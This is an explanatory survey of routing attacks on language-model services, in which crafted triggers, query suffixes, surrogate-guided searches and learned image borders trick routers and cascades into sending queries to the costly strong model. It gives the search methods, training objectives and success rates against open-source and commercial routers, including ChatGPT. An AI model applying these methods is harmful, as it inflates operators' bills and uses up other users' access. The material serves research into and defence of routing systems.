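# Routing attacks on language-model services: how they raise the operator's costs and use up other users' access to the strong model

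## How routing saves money, and who can be harmed when it is attacked

A routing attack on a language-model service is an attempt to make the service use its most expensive model for queries that a cheap one could answer. The target is any service that automatically chooses between models with different prices for each query. Without breaking in, an attacker can send queries that look harder than they are, or alter other people's queries, so that the software selects the wrong model. The operator, who runs the application and pays for its users' model calls, may then face a much larger bill. In some arrangements, the operator's costs barely change, but other users get weaker or slower answers.

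### What a query costs

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Suppliers charge by the token, and charge more for the text the model writes than for the text the customer sends. Anthropic's page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, its most capable generally available model in late 2026, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. Its page for *Claude Haiku 5.5*, a small and fast model, lists $0.10 and $0.50 for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens. At these rates, the strong model costs 80 times as much per token as the weak one, for both input and output.

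*Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (Elbakoury, Shah and Sharma, 2026) treats a query of 600 tokens and an answer of 400 as typical of a chat assistant. A million such queries cost $20,800 on Fable 5.2, the strong model, and $260 on Haiku 5.5, the weak one.

The strong model costs more and is better at some tasks, but for most queries the gap in quality is much narrower than the gap in price. According to Elbakoury and colleagues, small models do about as well as large ones on classification, extracting facts from a text, short questions and templated writing. They do worse on multi-step reasoning, ambiguous requests and specialist subjects. Easy queries make up most of the traffic in most applications, so an operator can send them to the weak model and keep the strong one for the rest.

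How much this saves depends on two numbers: the price ratio r between the models, and the share f of queries that go to the strong one. Compared with using the strong model for everything, the bill shrinks by a factor of

r / (f × r + 1 − f).

With r = 80 and f = 5%, the million queries above cost about $1,290, a sixteenth of what they would cost if the strong model answered them all. If half the queries go to the strong model, the cost falls only by about half. Routing can't cut costs by a factor larger than the ratio of the two models' prices. In OpenAI's *Flagship models* price list, GPT-6.2 Astra costs four times as much as GPT-6.2 Sol, so an operator who routes between those two can cut costs by at most a factor of four.

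Even at f = 5%, when only one query in twenty reaches the strong model, those queries account for four fifths of the cost. Routing is worthwhile because the strong model costs so much more per query, and for the same reason even a modest rise in f adds substantially to the operator's costs.

The formula somewhat overstates the saving from routing because it assumes that all queries are equally long, when hard ones tend to be longer. Elbakoury and colleagues give an extreme case with a price ratio of 25, in which 2% of queries go to the strong model and use a hundred times as many tokens as the others. The saving drops from about 17-fold to about 1.5-fold.

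### Routers and cascades

A router is a program that reads a query and picks the model before any answer is written. It computes a score S(x) for the query x, roughly an estimate of how much the query needs the strong model, and compares the score with a fixed number t, the threshold:

- if S(x) is at least t, the query goes to the strong model;
- otherwise it goes to the weak model.

A higher threshold therefore sends fewer queries to the strong model and lowers the bill. The scoring program has to be cheap and fast, or it would cancel the saving, so it is usually a small trained classifier. RouteLLM, an open-source set of routers that appears in most of the research on these attacks, offers several designs. One is a small language model that estimates which of the two models would give the better answer. Another compares the query with earlier queries for which people have judged the two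 models' answers.

In a cascade, the weak model answers first. A checker then judges the answer and passes the query to the strong model only if the answer looks uncertain. The operator pays for the weak model on every query, and also for the strong model when the checker rejects the answer. Ignoring the cost of the checker, the cascade costs less than going straight to the strong model as long as the checker accepts more than 1/r of the weak model's answers. For the Anthropic pair, that is one answer in 80, a low threshold.

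A router selects a model based only on the query, so an attacker must change how difficult the query appears. In a cascade, the attacker must make the weak model's answer look doubtful.

The evidence that either design delivers its theoretical saving is mixed. Elbakoury and colleagues ran a cascade from GPT-6 Luna to GPT-6.1 Sol, two OpenAI models whose list prices differ twentyfold, on 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. A second call to Luna supplied the confidence score. The cascade answered 97.95% of the problems correctly, against 97.88% for Sol alone, and cut the cost by a factor of 2.19, far less than the twentyfold difference in price. They also trained a router, but on 2,500 fresh questions it did no better than a random split of the same cost (96.28% correct against 96.32%). A router is worth using only if it can predict which queries the weak model will get wrong, and this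 one apparently could not.

### What the operator intends, and what the threshold guarantees

Operators calibrate the threshold t on a sample of queries. They compute each query's score and set t so that a chosen share of the sample scores at or above it. If an operator wants to send half the queries to the strong model, t is the median score of the sample.

Behind the chosen share stands an intention about the service as a whole, and Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, wrote that intention down formally. They use the term "control plane", borrowed from networking, for any software that directs queries among several language models. The operator has a policy for it, and in the simplest case the policy is a cap on a fraction. Over a run of q queries,

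(number of queries sent to the strong model) / q ≤ e.

With e = 0.05, at most one query in twenty may go to the strong model. Control-plane integrity means that nobody can write queries that subvert the choice of model. An attacker wins by producing a run of queries in which more than one in twenty goes to the strong model.

The policy applies to the whole run of queries, but the router handles one query at a time. Its rule, "strong model if S(x) is at least t", does not take into account how many queries have already gone to the strong model, so if every query in a day scores above t, they all go there. Calibration therefore meets the policy only when the mix of queries matches what the operator expected when drawing the sample.

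A router can send far more queries to the strong model than intended even when no one is attacking it. Shafran and colleagues first calibrated RouteLLM's routers on a large collection of questions that members of the public had put to chatbots, aiming to split queries evenly between the strong and weak models. When they applied the resulting thresholds to two standard test sets, one of multiple-choice questions and one of school mathematics, about 98% of the queries went to the strong model, so they had to recalibrate for each test set. The right threshold can vary widely with the type of question. In *RerouteGuard* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the threshold that splits queries evenly for the same router is 0.11 on a set of open-ended questions, 0.20 on the multiple-choice set and 0.34 on the mathematics problems.

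A legitimate change in what users ask can push spending over budget, so an operator who sees a rise in the share of queries going to the strong model cannot tell from that figure alone whether anyone is attacking. An attacker acts deliberately and usually uses a trigger, which is text or image content added to a query to change which model is chosen. Shafran and colleagues call theirs a "confounder gadget", a short string of tokens placed in front of the query. A single string can work for many different queries, and in their tests such strings sent most of the queries that would have gone to the weak model to the strong one.

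### Which services route in late 2026

The best-known router is the one OpenAI launched in ChatGPT with GPT-5 in 2025, which decided in real time which model should handle each request. Zhang and colleagues cite an estimate that it saved the company about $1.86 billion a year. OpenAI has since dismantled most of it, so it is no longer a good example. In December 2025 the company ended automatic switching to its slower "Thinking" model for free accounts and the low-priced Go plan, according to the release note quoted in Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*. By March 2026 the automatic mode had become an option in a settings menu, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI overhauls ChatGPT's model selection*. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for September 14 announce the end of automatic switching from the fast "Instant" mode to Thinking for the Plus and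 Pro plans as well, except where ChatGPT switches for safety reasons.

Some automatic routing survives in the products for companies. ChatGPT Business still has a setting that lets ChatGPT automatically think for longer when a user has selected Instant, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*. With GPT-6 selected, though, GPT-6 Sol powers both the fast and the slower levels, so the setting affects how long the model works rather than which model answers. In mid-2026, ChatGPT Enterprise had a true router, called "Auto router". OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu models limits* explained how administrators could redirect its reasoning requests to a smaller model that used none of the company's credits, which suggests that some customers had noticed what the router was costing them.

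Anthropic also moves queries between models automatically, but to limit misuse rather than to save money. Its safeguards pass many queries on biology and cybersecurity from Fable 5.2 to less capable models.

Routing to cut costs now happens mainly in applications that other companies build on these models. A developer can write a router, use an open-source design, or send all traffic through a commercial routing service such as Martian, NotDiamond or Unify, which chooses a model for each query. Shafran and colleagues report that Martian advertised savings of up to 98%. It is hard to tell from outside how many applications use routing. Elbakoury and colleagues believe that most still send every request to one fixed model, and such applications have no router to attack.

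### Who would attack a router, and why

The most ordinary motive for an attack is to get the strong model's answers cheaply. Suppose an operator charges half a cent per query and serves one query in twenty with Fable 5.2 and the rest with Haiku 5.5. At the prices above, the average query costs the operator about 0.13 cents, which leaves a comfortable margin. A customer who tricks the router into using Fable 5.2 every time pays half a cent for answers that cost the operator 2.1 cents each, so the operator loses about 1.6 cents per query. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage and write the attacker's gain as Y − X, where X is the application's charge per query and Y is the strong model's cost. The customer wants good answers to real questions, so a trigger is useful here only if it doesn't make the answers worse.

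A saboteur doesn't need the answers to meet that requirement. *Chatter Attack* (2026), which is about making models write at needless length, names malicious users and business competitors as people who might want to run up a service's costs. This is usually called cost inflation or "denial of wallet". A saboteur who sends queries from their own account may not need a trigger, because the router is designed to send difficult questions to the strong model. A defence that looks only for tampering would miss these queries. A trigger is still convenient, because easy questions are in unlimited supply and one string can work for all of them.

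Other attackers alter queries that are not their own. In the cost attacks that Zhang and colleagues describe, the adversary is typically a middleman who intercepts harmless queries and puts a trigger in front of each. *Chatter Attack* gives realistic places for such tampering: an untrustworthy proxy that relays calls to a model supplier, or a document or code repository that a user's query pulls in. The user's question must come through unharmed, or the user will notice. If it does, there is little to notice, because the answer comes from the better model and may well be better than usual. (The same technique can push queries towards a weaker or less guarded model, which is a separate problem with other victims.)

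### Where the harm falls

The immediate effect in all of these cases is that more queries reach the strong model than the operator planned. Who is harmed depends on how the operator has arranged access to that model.

If the threshold is fixed and nothing limits the number of strong-model calls, the supplier charges the operator the strong model's rate for every rerouted query. Other users notice nothing, because their queries go to the same models as they would without the attack.

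Many operators would limit the bill with a shared quota, which caps strong-model calls or spending across all users, and a fallback, which sends queries to a weaker model when the strong one is over its limit or unavailable. The quota protects the operator's budget, but if an attacker uses it up, other users' hard questions go to the weak model however high they score. An operator who raises the threshold because a larger share of queries is going to the strong model causes a milder form of the same problem. The attacker's queries, with their inflated scores, may still clear the new threshold, while other people's moderately hard questions no longer do.

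If the operator runs the strong model on its own machines, it pays no charge per token, but its hardware limits how many queries it can handle. Extra queries join the queue for the same processors, so everyone else who needs the strong model waits longer. The operator's bill hardly changes, at least until it buys more machines.

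## How an attacker makes a router choose the strong model

To make a router choose the strong model, an attacker needs a trigger c that raises the query's score S(x) above the threshold t without changing the question. A trained program computes the score, and anyone who can run it can search for a trigger by trial and error.

### The search

Shafran and colleagues published a simple way of doing this in January 2025. It is a hill-climbing search, which makes small random changes and keeps the ones that help. Their trigger is ten tokens long, and at the start all ten are the same token. Each round has four steps:

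1. Pick one of the ten positions at random.
2. Draw 32 tokens at random from the vocabulary and put each in that position, which gives 32 new versions of the trigger.
3. Compute the router's score for the current trigger and for each new version.
4. Keep the version with the highest score.

If B is the set of these 33 versions and c‖x means the trigger followed by the query, the new trigger is

c′ = the c in B for which S(c‖x) is largest.

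The current trigger is always among the candidates, so the score never falls from one round to the next. The search runs for at most 100 rounds and stops early if 25 rounds pass without a change. On average, the triggers stopped improving after 58 rounds, or about 1,900 trial versions. The search takes little time and compute when the router does. Finding a trigger for the slowest of the four routers in the study took about half an hour on a machine with one graphics processor.

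The attacker must be able to see the score but doesn't need to know the threshold, because the search can raise the score as far as possible.

### Why one trigger works for many queries

Searching separately for each query would be slow, and a middleman who alters other people's queries may not have time for it. Shafran and colleagues therefore ran the search once without a query, maximising S(c) alone, and put the result in front of every query.

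Adding a query x after the trigger c can lower the score, so S(c‖x) is sometimes less than S(c). Shafran and colleagues found that many queries had this effect with some of the routers. But the attack only needs the combined score to stay above the threshold. If the threshold is 0.2 and the trigger alone scores 0.6, a query that lowers the combined score to 0.4 still goes to the strong model. The higher the search raises the trigger's own score, the larger the drop the attack can tolerate.

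The attacker can add the trigger to every query, without guessing which ones the router would have sent to the weak model. In the tests with full access to the router, the trigger never moved a query from the strong model to the weak one.

The trigger works about as well at the end of a query as at the front. Five tokens were too few to shift the scores, while 20 or 50 worked somewhat better than ten. Searching for a new trigger for each query works slightly better, with 96% to 100% of the queries bound for the weak model going to the strong one instead.

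### How often it works when the attacker knows the router

The main experiment used four routers from the open-source RouteLLM set:

- a similarity router, the design that compares a query with earlier ones;
- a matrix-factorisation router, which learns a numerical profile of each model and matches the query against it;
- a classifier built on BERT, a small and fairly old language model;
- a classifier built on Llama-3-8B, a larger language model, which rates the query's difficulty from 1 to 5.

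Shafran and colleagues used 72 open-ended questions from MT-Bench, 100 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K as test queries. They made ten triggers for each router. The thresholds split each set of queries about evenly between the two models.

They report the upgrade rate, the share of queries bound for the weak model that the trigger moves to the strong one. These are the averages over the ten triggers:

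| Queries | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 100% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Multiple-choice | 90% | 78% | 100% | 95% |
| Mathematics | 98% | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Zhang and colleagues repeated the attack on the same four routers as part of a wider measurement study. On the mathematics problems they found upgrade rates between 85.8% and 99.2%. The matrix-factorisation router held up better on multiple-choice questions, at under 70%, which fits its weaker result in the original study. (Shafran and colleagues call this a white-box attack. Zhang and colleagues call it grey-box, since it uses the router's scores and not its internal weights.)

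Both teams set the threshold at the median, so a trigger only had to lift a query from the lower half of the scores into the upper half. An operator who wants one query in twenty to reach the strong model would set the threshold much higher, and neither team tested the RouteLLM routers that way. Zhang and colleagues report how far the scores rose, which gives some idea of how the triggers would do against a higher threshold. On the mathematics problems, triggers raised the matrix-factorisation router's score by an average of 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to clear almost any threshold. The similarity router's score rose by only 0.016, but its scores lie so close together that this still pushed about nine in ten of the queries meant for the weak model over the median. A stricter threshold might well have stopped many of them.

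### Why strange text looks hard

A router cannot directly measure a query's difficulty. It learns which features of a text tended to accompany queries that needed the strong model, and those features can be crude. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) tested a router built on a language model, which sent 100% of simple mathematics questions and 92% of simple coding tasks to the strong model. The router was apparently reacting to the subject of each query rather than its difficulty.

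Meaningless text also seems to make routers choose the strong model. Ten random tokens, added without any search, moved between 6% and 97% of the queries that would have gone to the weak model, depending on the router and the type of question. The search also did better when it drew candidate tokens uniformly than when it favoured tokens that are common in ordinary writing. Shafran and colleagues suspect that less natural text confuses the router more. They also searched for triggers that would lower the score. Against the Llama-3-8B router, these triggers instead moved at least a fifth of the queries meant for the weak model to the strong one, and almost none from the strong model to the weak one.

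Zhang and colleagues studied the same kind of router using 1,129 queries that it consistently scored as simple and 1,156 that it consistently scored as complex. They added triggers to both groups, extracted the numbers in the router's last layer, which represent each query just before the router computes its score, and plotted them in two dimensions. The queries with triggers formed a tight cluster, well away from the ordinary simple queries and closer to the ordinary complex ones. The router therefore represents a simple query with a trigger more like a complex query. The evidence covers one router, and a two-dimensional plot leaves out most of the information in the original numbers. The clustering also helps in detecting altered queries, which a later section covers.

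### Why telling the router failed

A simpler attack is to state in plain English that the query is complex and should go to the best model. Instructions of this kind often work on chatbots. Shafran and colleagues tested four wordings, two of their own and two written by language models, on all four routers and all three sets of questions. The instruction moved more than 90% of the queries bound for the weak model to the strong one in only seven of the 48 combinations. It moved none on the matrix-factorisation router, and on mathematics problems it caused that router to send the weak model every query that would otherwise have gone to the strong one.

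This is probably because these routers, unlike chatbots, are trained to produce a number rather than to follow instructions in the text. A router scores a sentence claiming that the query is complex like any other text, and a short, polite English sentence may look like part of an easy query.

Readable text can work if it resembles hard queries instead of describing them. Zhang and colleagues tested a method from earlier work by other researchers, in which a language model extracts the common features of a collection of hard queries and writes a trigger from them. The method sent the strong model between 41% and 90% of the mathematics problems that would otherwise have gone to the weak one. They class the attacker as having no knowledge of the router, but they chose the hard queries using scores from the four routers they then attacked.

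Although plain instructions failed in this case, they may work on routers of other designs. Elbakoury and colleagues warn against giving untrusted user text directly to a router that is allowed to relax its own rules, which would be a real danger if the router were a general-purpose language model. The GPT-5 router in ChatGPT was designed to take requests into account, so users could ask for the slower model. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the router based its choice on the type and complexity of the input, the need for tools, and the user's explicit intent, such as a request to think hard.

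### Triggers made on one router and used on another

Most attackers can't see the scores of the router they want to attack. They can download an open-source router, make a trigger for it and hope the trigger also works on the target. Shafran and colleagues tried every pairing of their four routers. The average upgrade rate was 70%, compared with 94% when the attacker could search on the target itself. Longer triggers transferred better, with an average of 81% for 20 tokens and 84% for 50.

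Success rates vary widely around these averages. On multiple-choice questions, triggers developed on the matrix-factorisation router moved 82% of the similarity router's weak-bound queries to the strong model, while triggers developed on the BERT router moved only 16% of the matrix-factorisation router's. Zhang and colleagues also found uneven transfer. For most groups of triggers, more than half of the combinations of router and question set gave an upgrade rate above 60%, and the BERT router was the easiest target. An attacker who relies on transfer therefore can't know in advance whether a given trigger will work, and needs a way to check.

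Some transfer among these four routers is expected, since all of them learned from the same human judgements. In a harder test in late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried the 40 triggers they had made on the open-source routers against three commercial routers, using the 72 open-ended questions.

The attack worked well on Unify. The router was set to choose between GPT-4o and the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B, with weights that sent 49% of the unaltered queries to GPT-4o. The average upgrade rate was between 79% and 91%, depending on which router the triggers came from.

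The attack had little effect on NotDiamond, which already sent 82% of unaltered queries to GPT-4o, leaving few to upgrade. The triggers upgraded only 15% to 21% of the remaining queries and moved 1% to 3% of the queries that had gone to GPT-4o down to the weak model, so the strong model's share rose by at most three percentage points. With OpenAI's o1-mini as the strong model, its share before the attack was 54%, and the triggers upgraded only 13% to 16% of the rest. An operator would have trouble noticing the attack, though Shafran and colleagues call it "still effective" here.

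OpenRouter sells access to many suppliers' models through one interface. Without a trigger, its router sent 96% of the queries to Llama-3-70b and 4% to GPT-4o. Nine of the 40 triggers sent every query to GPT-4o, and the other 31 had no effect. Shafran and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. Nine working triggers are enough for an attacker who can see which model answered and discard the triggers that fail.

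These results are now mainly of historical interest. A June 2026 copy of OpenRouter's *Auto Router* documentation describes a router that ran on NotDiamond's technology. OpenRouter has since replaced that technology. A fast model now rates eleven aspects of each request, including how hard it is and whether more thinking would help. A separate policy then weighs the rating against live prices and benchmark results, and picks both a model and a level of reasoning effort. The router also tends not to change models mid-conversation. The published attacks all predate this design, so how well it resists them is unknown.

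### R2A: learning the router from its decisions

Unlike transfer, the R2A method described in *Route to Rome Attack* (Tang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses information the attacker learns about the target. The attacker needs only the name of the model that answered each query, not any scores.

Many routing services tell the customer which model answered a request. OpenRouter includes the model's name in its response, and a customer can also ask for the list of models considered and the reason for the choice. Tang and colleagues list NotDiamond, Switchpoint and Microsoft's Azure router as other services that show the chosen model. The customer is usually the operator, however, and people who use the operator's application may never see the name. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that an attacker can see it may fail in some deployments. An attacker who knows which routing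 service an application uses could still open an account there and study the router directly, although the operator's settings might differ.

The attacker first sends the target router 120 ordinary queries, 40 from each of three benchmarks, and records which model answers each one. The queries cost less than a dollar in total. The attacker then uses these 120 routing decisions to train a surrogate, a router that imitates the target.

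A hundred and twenty examples are far too few to train a good router from nothing, so most of the surrogate is ready-made. It combines up to five open-source routers of different designs with one very small new router. Each router k gives a list of scores z_k, one for each model that the target can choose, and the surrogate's prediction is

softmax(α₀z₀ + α₁z₁ + … + α₅z₅),

where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and the weights α are positive and add up to 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the surrogate's choices match the 120 observed ones. If the target behaves much like an existing open-source router, that router gets a large weight. The small new router, z₀, covers behaviour that none of the others can reproduce. When the target was itself one of the five, Tang and colleagues left it out of the surrogate.

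The attacker then looks for a trigger, here a query suffix of at most 30 tokens, that makes the surrogate choose a strong model. Shafran and colleagues tried replacement tokens blindly, whereas R2A uses the surrogate's gradients to shortlist promising replacements for each position. The gradients estimate how much the result would change if a given token changed. In each round, R2A tries 64 variants of the suffix built from the shortlists and keeps the best. The search starts with one query and adds another only when the suffix works on all the queries so far, which favours a suffix that works on queries in general.

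The gradients of different routers vary greatly in size, so R2A rescales them before adding them up. Otherwise, one router would dominate the search. When Tang and colleagues removed this step, the success rate on the matrix-factorisation router fell from 0.95 to 0.49. Removing the small new router lowered the success rate on RouterDC, an open-source router from another research group, from 0.83 to 0.30.

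Observing more of the router's decisions helps the attacker up to a point. Going from 80 to 120 observed decisions raised the success rate on the BERT router from 0.58 to 0.87, but for most routers further queries added little. Computing time is a larger obstacle than access. One round of the search takes about half a minute on a single graphics processor, so the maximum of 3,000 rounds would take 26 hours, though the search usually stops well before that.

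### What R2A's success rate counts

Tang and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of all queries that reach a strong model once the suffix is in place. That includes queries that would have gone there anyway. An open-source router called GraphRouter, for example, sent every mathematics problem to a strong model with no suffix at all, and R2A still scores a perfect 1.00 on it. Shafran and colleagues' upgrade rate leaves such queries out, so the two measures can't be compared directly. (An appendix by Tang and colleagues describes their measure as counting only queries that change from weak to strong. It can't be what they computed, because unaltered queries would then always score zero.)

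A rough conversion is possible. If a share b of queries reached a strong model before the attack and a share a afterwards, the upgrade rate was at least

(a − b) / (1 − b),

and exactly that if the suffix moved no query the other way. Applied to the averages over six sets of questions, this gives:

| Target router | Strong share without suffix | With R2A | Upgrade rate, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
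| Matrix factorisation | 0.56 | 0.95 | 89% |
| BERT | 0.40 | 0.89 | 82% |
| RouterDC | 0.72 | 0.94 | 79% |
| Similarity | 0.24 | 0.77 | 70% |
| OpenRouter | 0.27 | 0.74 | 64% |
| GraphRouter | 0.64 | 0.87 | 64% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.62 | 0.81 | 50% |
| P2L | 0.67 | 0.74 | 21% |

With the suffix added, OpenRouter and P2L, an open-source router that ranks models by predicted human preference, both send 74% of queries to the strong model. The suffix redirected most of the queries that OpenRouter would otherwise have sent to a weaker model, but only about a fifth of those on P2L. A stock phrase asking the model to reason step by step worked equally well on P2L, so searching for a suffix gained nothing there.

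The OpenRouter result matters most in practice because it is the only commercial router in the table, but it is also the least steady. On the mathematics problems, the share of unaltered queries going to a strong model averaged 0.37 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The router evidently behaved very differently from one run to the next, for reasons unrelated to the attack. Results were mixed on the sets where it was steady. The share of queries going to a strong model rose from 0.25 to 0.93 on RouterArena, a varied collection made for testing routers, and from 0 to 0.31 on short factual questions. On a set of difficult real-world requests, it rose from 0.57 to 0.61, which is within the noise. R2A clearly can move queries to a strong model on this router, but the average rise of 0.47 is a loose estimate.

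R2A outperformed Shafran and colleagues' triggers on every router where Tang and colleagues compared the two, and the older triggers reached only 0.44 on OpenRouter. The comparison somewhat favours R2A, because R2A learned from 120 decisions by each target router, while Tang and colleagues made the older triggers on the similarity router and transferred them to the targets.

### The test on GPT-5

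Tang and colleagues also tried R2A on ChatGPT while it still had an automatic mode that chose between GPT-5's fast and slow versions. ChatGPT didn't show which version it had chosen, so they couldn't train a surrogate on its choices and used suffixes from the OpenRouter experiment instead. They asked it 50 questions, with and without a suffix, and looked for signs that the slower "Thinking" version had answered.

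One sign was that a language model judging answer quality preferred the answer to the altered query for 32 of 50 questions (64%). Fifty flips of a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven about one time in fifteen.

The style of the answers gives stronger evidence. Tang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell Thinking answers from Instant ones by their wording. Known Thinking answers scored 0.87 on average, and known Instant answers scored 0.23. Answers from the automatic mode averaged 0.41 without the suffix and 0.69 with it. If those averages reflect a simple mixture of the two kinds of answer, the share of Thinking answers rose from about 28% to about 72%.

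That calculation assumes that the suffix affects only the choice of version. But the suffix is also part of the model's input, and an odd string at the end of a question might make the fast version write more carefully or at greater length. Either effect could lead both the classifier and the judge to wrongly indicate a change of version. Thinking time would be a more direct measure, and for one question about the pressure of carbon dioxide it rose from zero to 51 seconds. Tang and colleagues don't give a count for the other 49 questions. The suffix probably changed ChatGPT's choices, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Most of that router is gone, so nobody can now repeat the test on the same system.

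### What triggers do to the answers

In the experiments, triggers rarely made answers worse, and answers often improved because a better model wrote them. Zhang and colleagues paired a strong model that solved 58% of the mathematics problems with a weak one that solved 14%. When the routers split queries evenly between the two, the service solved between 33% and 38%. Triggers from the hill-climbing search raised that to between 55% and 58%, close to the strong model's own score.

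How much rerouting improves answers depends on the gap between the models. In Shafran and colleagues' main experiment, the strong and weak models answered 66% and 64% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, and rerouting barely changed accuracy. With GPT-4 as the strong model, rerouting raised accuracy on the same type of question from 76–78% to 81–84%. A saboteur can make the operator pay for the strong model in either case, but a customer benefits only if the strong model is noticeably better.

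These scores reflect both the better model and any damage the trigger does. To separate the two, Tang and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 30 mathematics problems with and without R2A's suffixes, with no router involved. Without a suffix, GPT-4 scored 81.6% in one comparison and 89.7% in another. Adding a suffix raised the first score to 87.8%, and adding a different suffix left the second unchanged. Because the scores without a suffix differed by about eight points, the test rules out serious damage but could easily miss a loss of a few points.

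Shafran and colleagues saw very few refusals. Some responses included a remark that part of the query looked like a jumble of characters, followed by an answer to the question. A customer who added the trigger can ignore the remark, but a user whose query someone else altered would have reason to wonder where the characters came from.

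## How an attacker makes a cascade pass queries to the strong model

A cascade decides whether to use the strong model only after the weak model has answered. It passes, or "defers", the query x to the strong model when the weak model's confidence in its answer, c(x), is below a threshold t. A trigger that makes a question look hard to a router may therefore have no effect on a cascade. The attacker has to lower the weak model's confidence in an answer it would normally give with high confidence.

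### Why the confidence test is open to attack

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, worked out what an ideal cascade would do. It would pass a query on only if

P(strong model is right) − P(weak model is right) > m,

where m is the gain in accuracy that justifies the extra cost. An ordinary cascade uses the weak model's confidence as an estimate of its chance of being right, and ignores the strong model's chance. This is cheap, because the operator needn't run the strong model to decide, and it works well if the strong model is about equally reliable on all queries. It can work badly when live queries differ from the ones the operator prepared for. An attacker can create such a difference on purpose, so that confidence is low even on questions the weak model can answer.

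Jitkrittum and colleagues got better results under such shifts by training a separate program to make the decision, but an attacker can target that program too. In *Adversarial Robustness in Two-Stage Learning-to-Defer*, Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2025) altered inputs so that a trained allocator sent them to an expert the attacker chose, such as a partner who earns a fee per query.

The attacker has to make the weak model unsure, not just wrong, because a model can be wrong with high confidence. *A Panda?* (Hong, Kaya and colleagues, 2020) showed this on image classifiers that stop computing as soon as an early layer is confident. A standard attack designed to cause errors cut one classifier's accuracy from 89% to 10%, but the classifier stopped slightly earlier than before. A second attack, which pushed the early layers towards giving every label the same probability, removed 90%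 to 100% of the classifiers' ability to stop early and usually hurt accuracy too.

### The Forced Deferral Attack

*Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, June 2026) applies a similar idea to cascades of language models that answer questions about pictures. Its Forced Deferral Attack puts a learned border around the picture and leaves the text of the question unchanged. The border is 16 pixels wide on an image 448 pixels square, and the attack shrinks the original picture to fit inside, so the border covers none of it. The attacker trains the border once and can then use it on any number of pictures.

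The attacker in this scenario is a customer who wants the strong model's answer, so the strong model must still be able to read the picture. The attacker also doesn't know how the cascade measures confidence. Liu and colleagues tested three measures:

- answer probability, the probability that the weak model gives to the answer letter it writes;
- inverse perplexity, an average of the probabilities of all the tokens in its response;
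- agreement, the overlap in wording between five responses to the same query.

All three depend on the probabilities that the weak model assigns to possible next tokens. When nearly all the probability falls on one token at each step, all three measures tend to be high. The attack therefore spreads the probability over more tokens and doesn't target any particular measure. Training the border takes four steps:

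1. Give the weak model the original picture and question. Record its answer and, at each position i in the answer, its raw scores z_i for all possible next tokens.
2. Flatten those scores into a less concentrated set of probabilities, q_i = softmax(z_i / T), with a "temperature" T greater than 1.
3. Give the weak model the picture with the border, the same question and the recorded answer up to position i, and read off its new probabilities p_i(δ), where δ stands for the border's pixels.
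4. Adjust δ to bring p_i(δ) closer to q_i.

The training looks for the border that minimises

the average of KL(q_i ‖ p_i(δ)) over all training pictures and answer positions,

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are equal.

Liu and colleagues used temperatures of 3 and 4. Suppose the weak model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. With T = 3, the targets become 0.58, 0.26 and 0.16. The order stays the same, but the top answer's lead is much smaller.

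### Why flattening beats maximum uncertainty

Aiming for maximum uncertainty, a more obvious target in which every token in the vocabulary is equally likely, gained the attacker nothing. Liu and colleagues trained a border that way for comparison, using a cascade of two Gemma 4 models and a threshold meant to pass 10% of queries to the strong model. The cascade answered 87 of 117 test questions correctly with no attack, 85 to 87 with the maximum-uncertainty target, depending on the confidence measure, and about 104 or 105 with the flattened target.

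Liu and colleagues' explanation is that a uniform target discards the information about which answers were plausible, which can pull the model away from the original question and spoil the strong model's answer too. The flattened target keeps the original ranking. But the comparison reports only accuracy, so another possible explanation is that the border trained for maximum uncertainty failed to get queries passed to the strong model. A thin border may be unable to bring the probabilities of more than a hundred thousand tokens close to equal.

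The trigger's placement also matters. Noise spread over the whole picture, trained with the same flattened target, gave lower accuracy than the border under all three measures. Borders 32 or 48 pixels wide tended to do worse than the 16-pixel one, probably because they leave less room for the picture.

### How well the attack works

The experiments used two pairs of open-weight models: Gemma 4 E2B with the 26B version, and Qwen3-VL-2B with the 32B version. The questions came from MMBench, MMMU and ScienceQA, three multiple-choice benchmarks with pictures. For each confidence measure, Liu and colleagues used unaltered training questions to set a threshold that would pass a planned share of them to the strong model. They kept that threshold fixed during the attack.

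With the border, nearly all queries went to the strong model in most settings, even when the planned share was small. Blurring the pictures had almost no effect. Telling the model to argue against its first choice had a moderate effect.

The average confidence scores on MMMU show how far the border moved each measure:

| Confidence measure | Gemma, before → after | Qwen, before → after |
|---|---|---|
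| Answer probability | 0.87 → 0.04 | 0.73 → 0.09 |
| Inverse perplexity | 0.86 → 0.49 | 0.80 → 0.59 |
| Agreement | 0.55 → 0.30 | 0.48 → 0.24 |

A model that split its probability evenly among four answer letters would give each 0.25. An average of 0.04 means that the border usually spread the probability well beyond the valid answers. The weak model's answer may then be useless, but the user never sees it once the query has gone to the strong model.

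The customer gets better answers as a result. At a planned share of 10%, with answer probability as the measure, the Gemma cascade's accuracy on MMBench rose from 0.744 to 0.897. That is only 18 more correct answers on a test set of 117, but accuracy rose by similar amounts on larger sets, from 0.402 to 0.551 on MMMU (910 questions) and from 0.748 to 0.873 on ScienceQA (2,017 questions). The Qwen cascade also improved on all three benchmarks.

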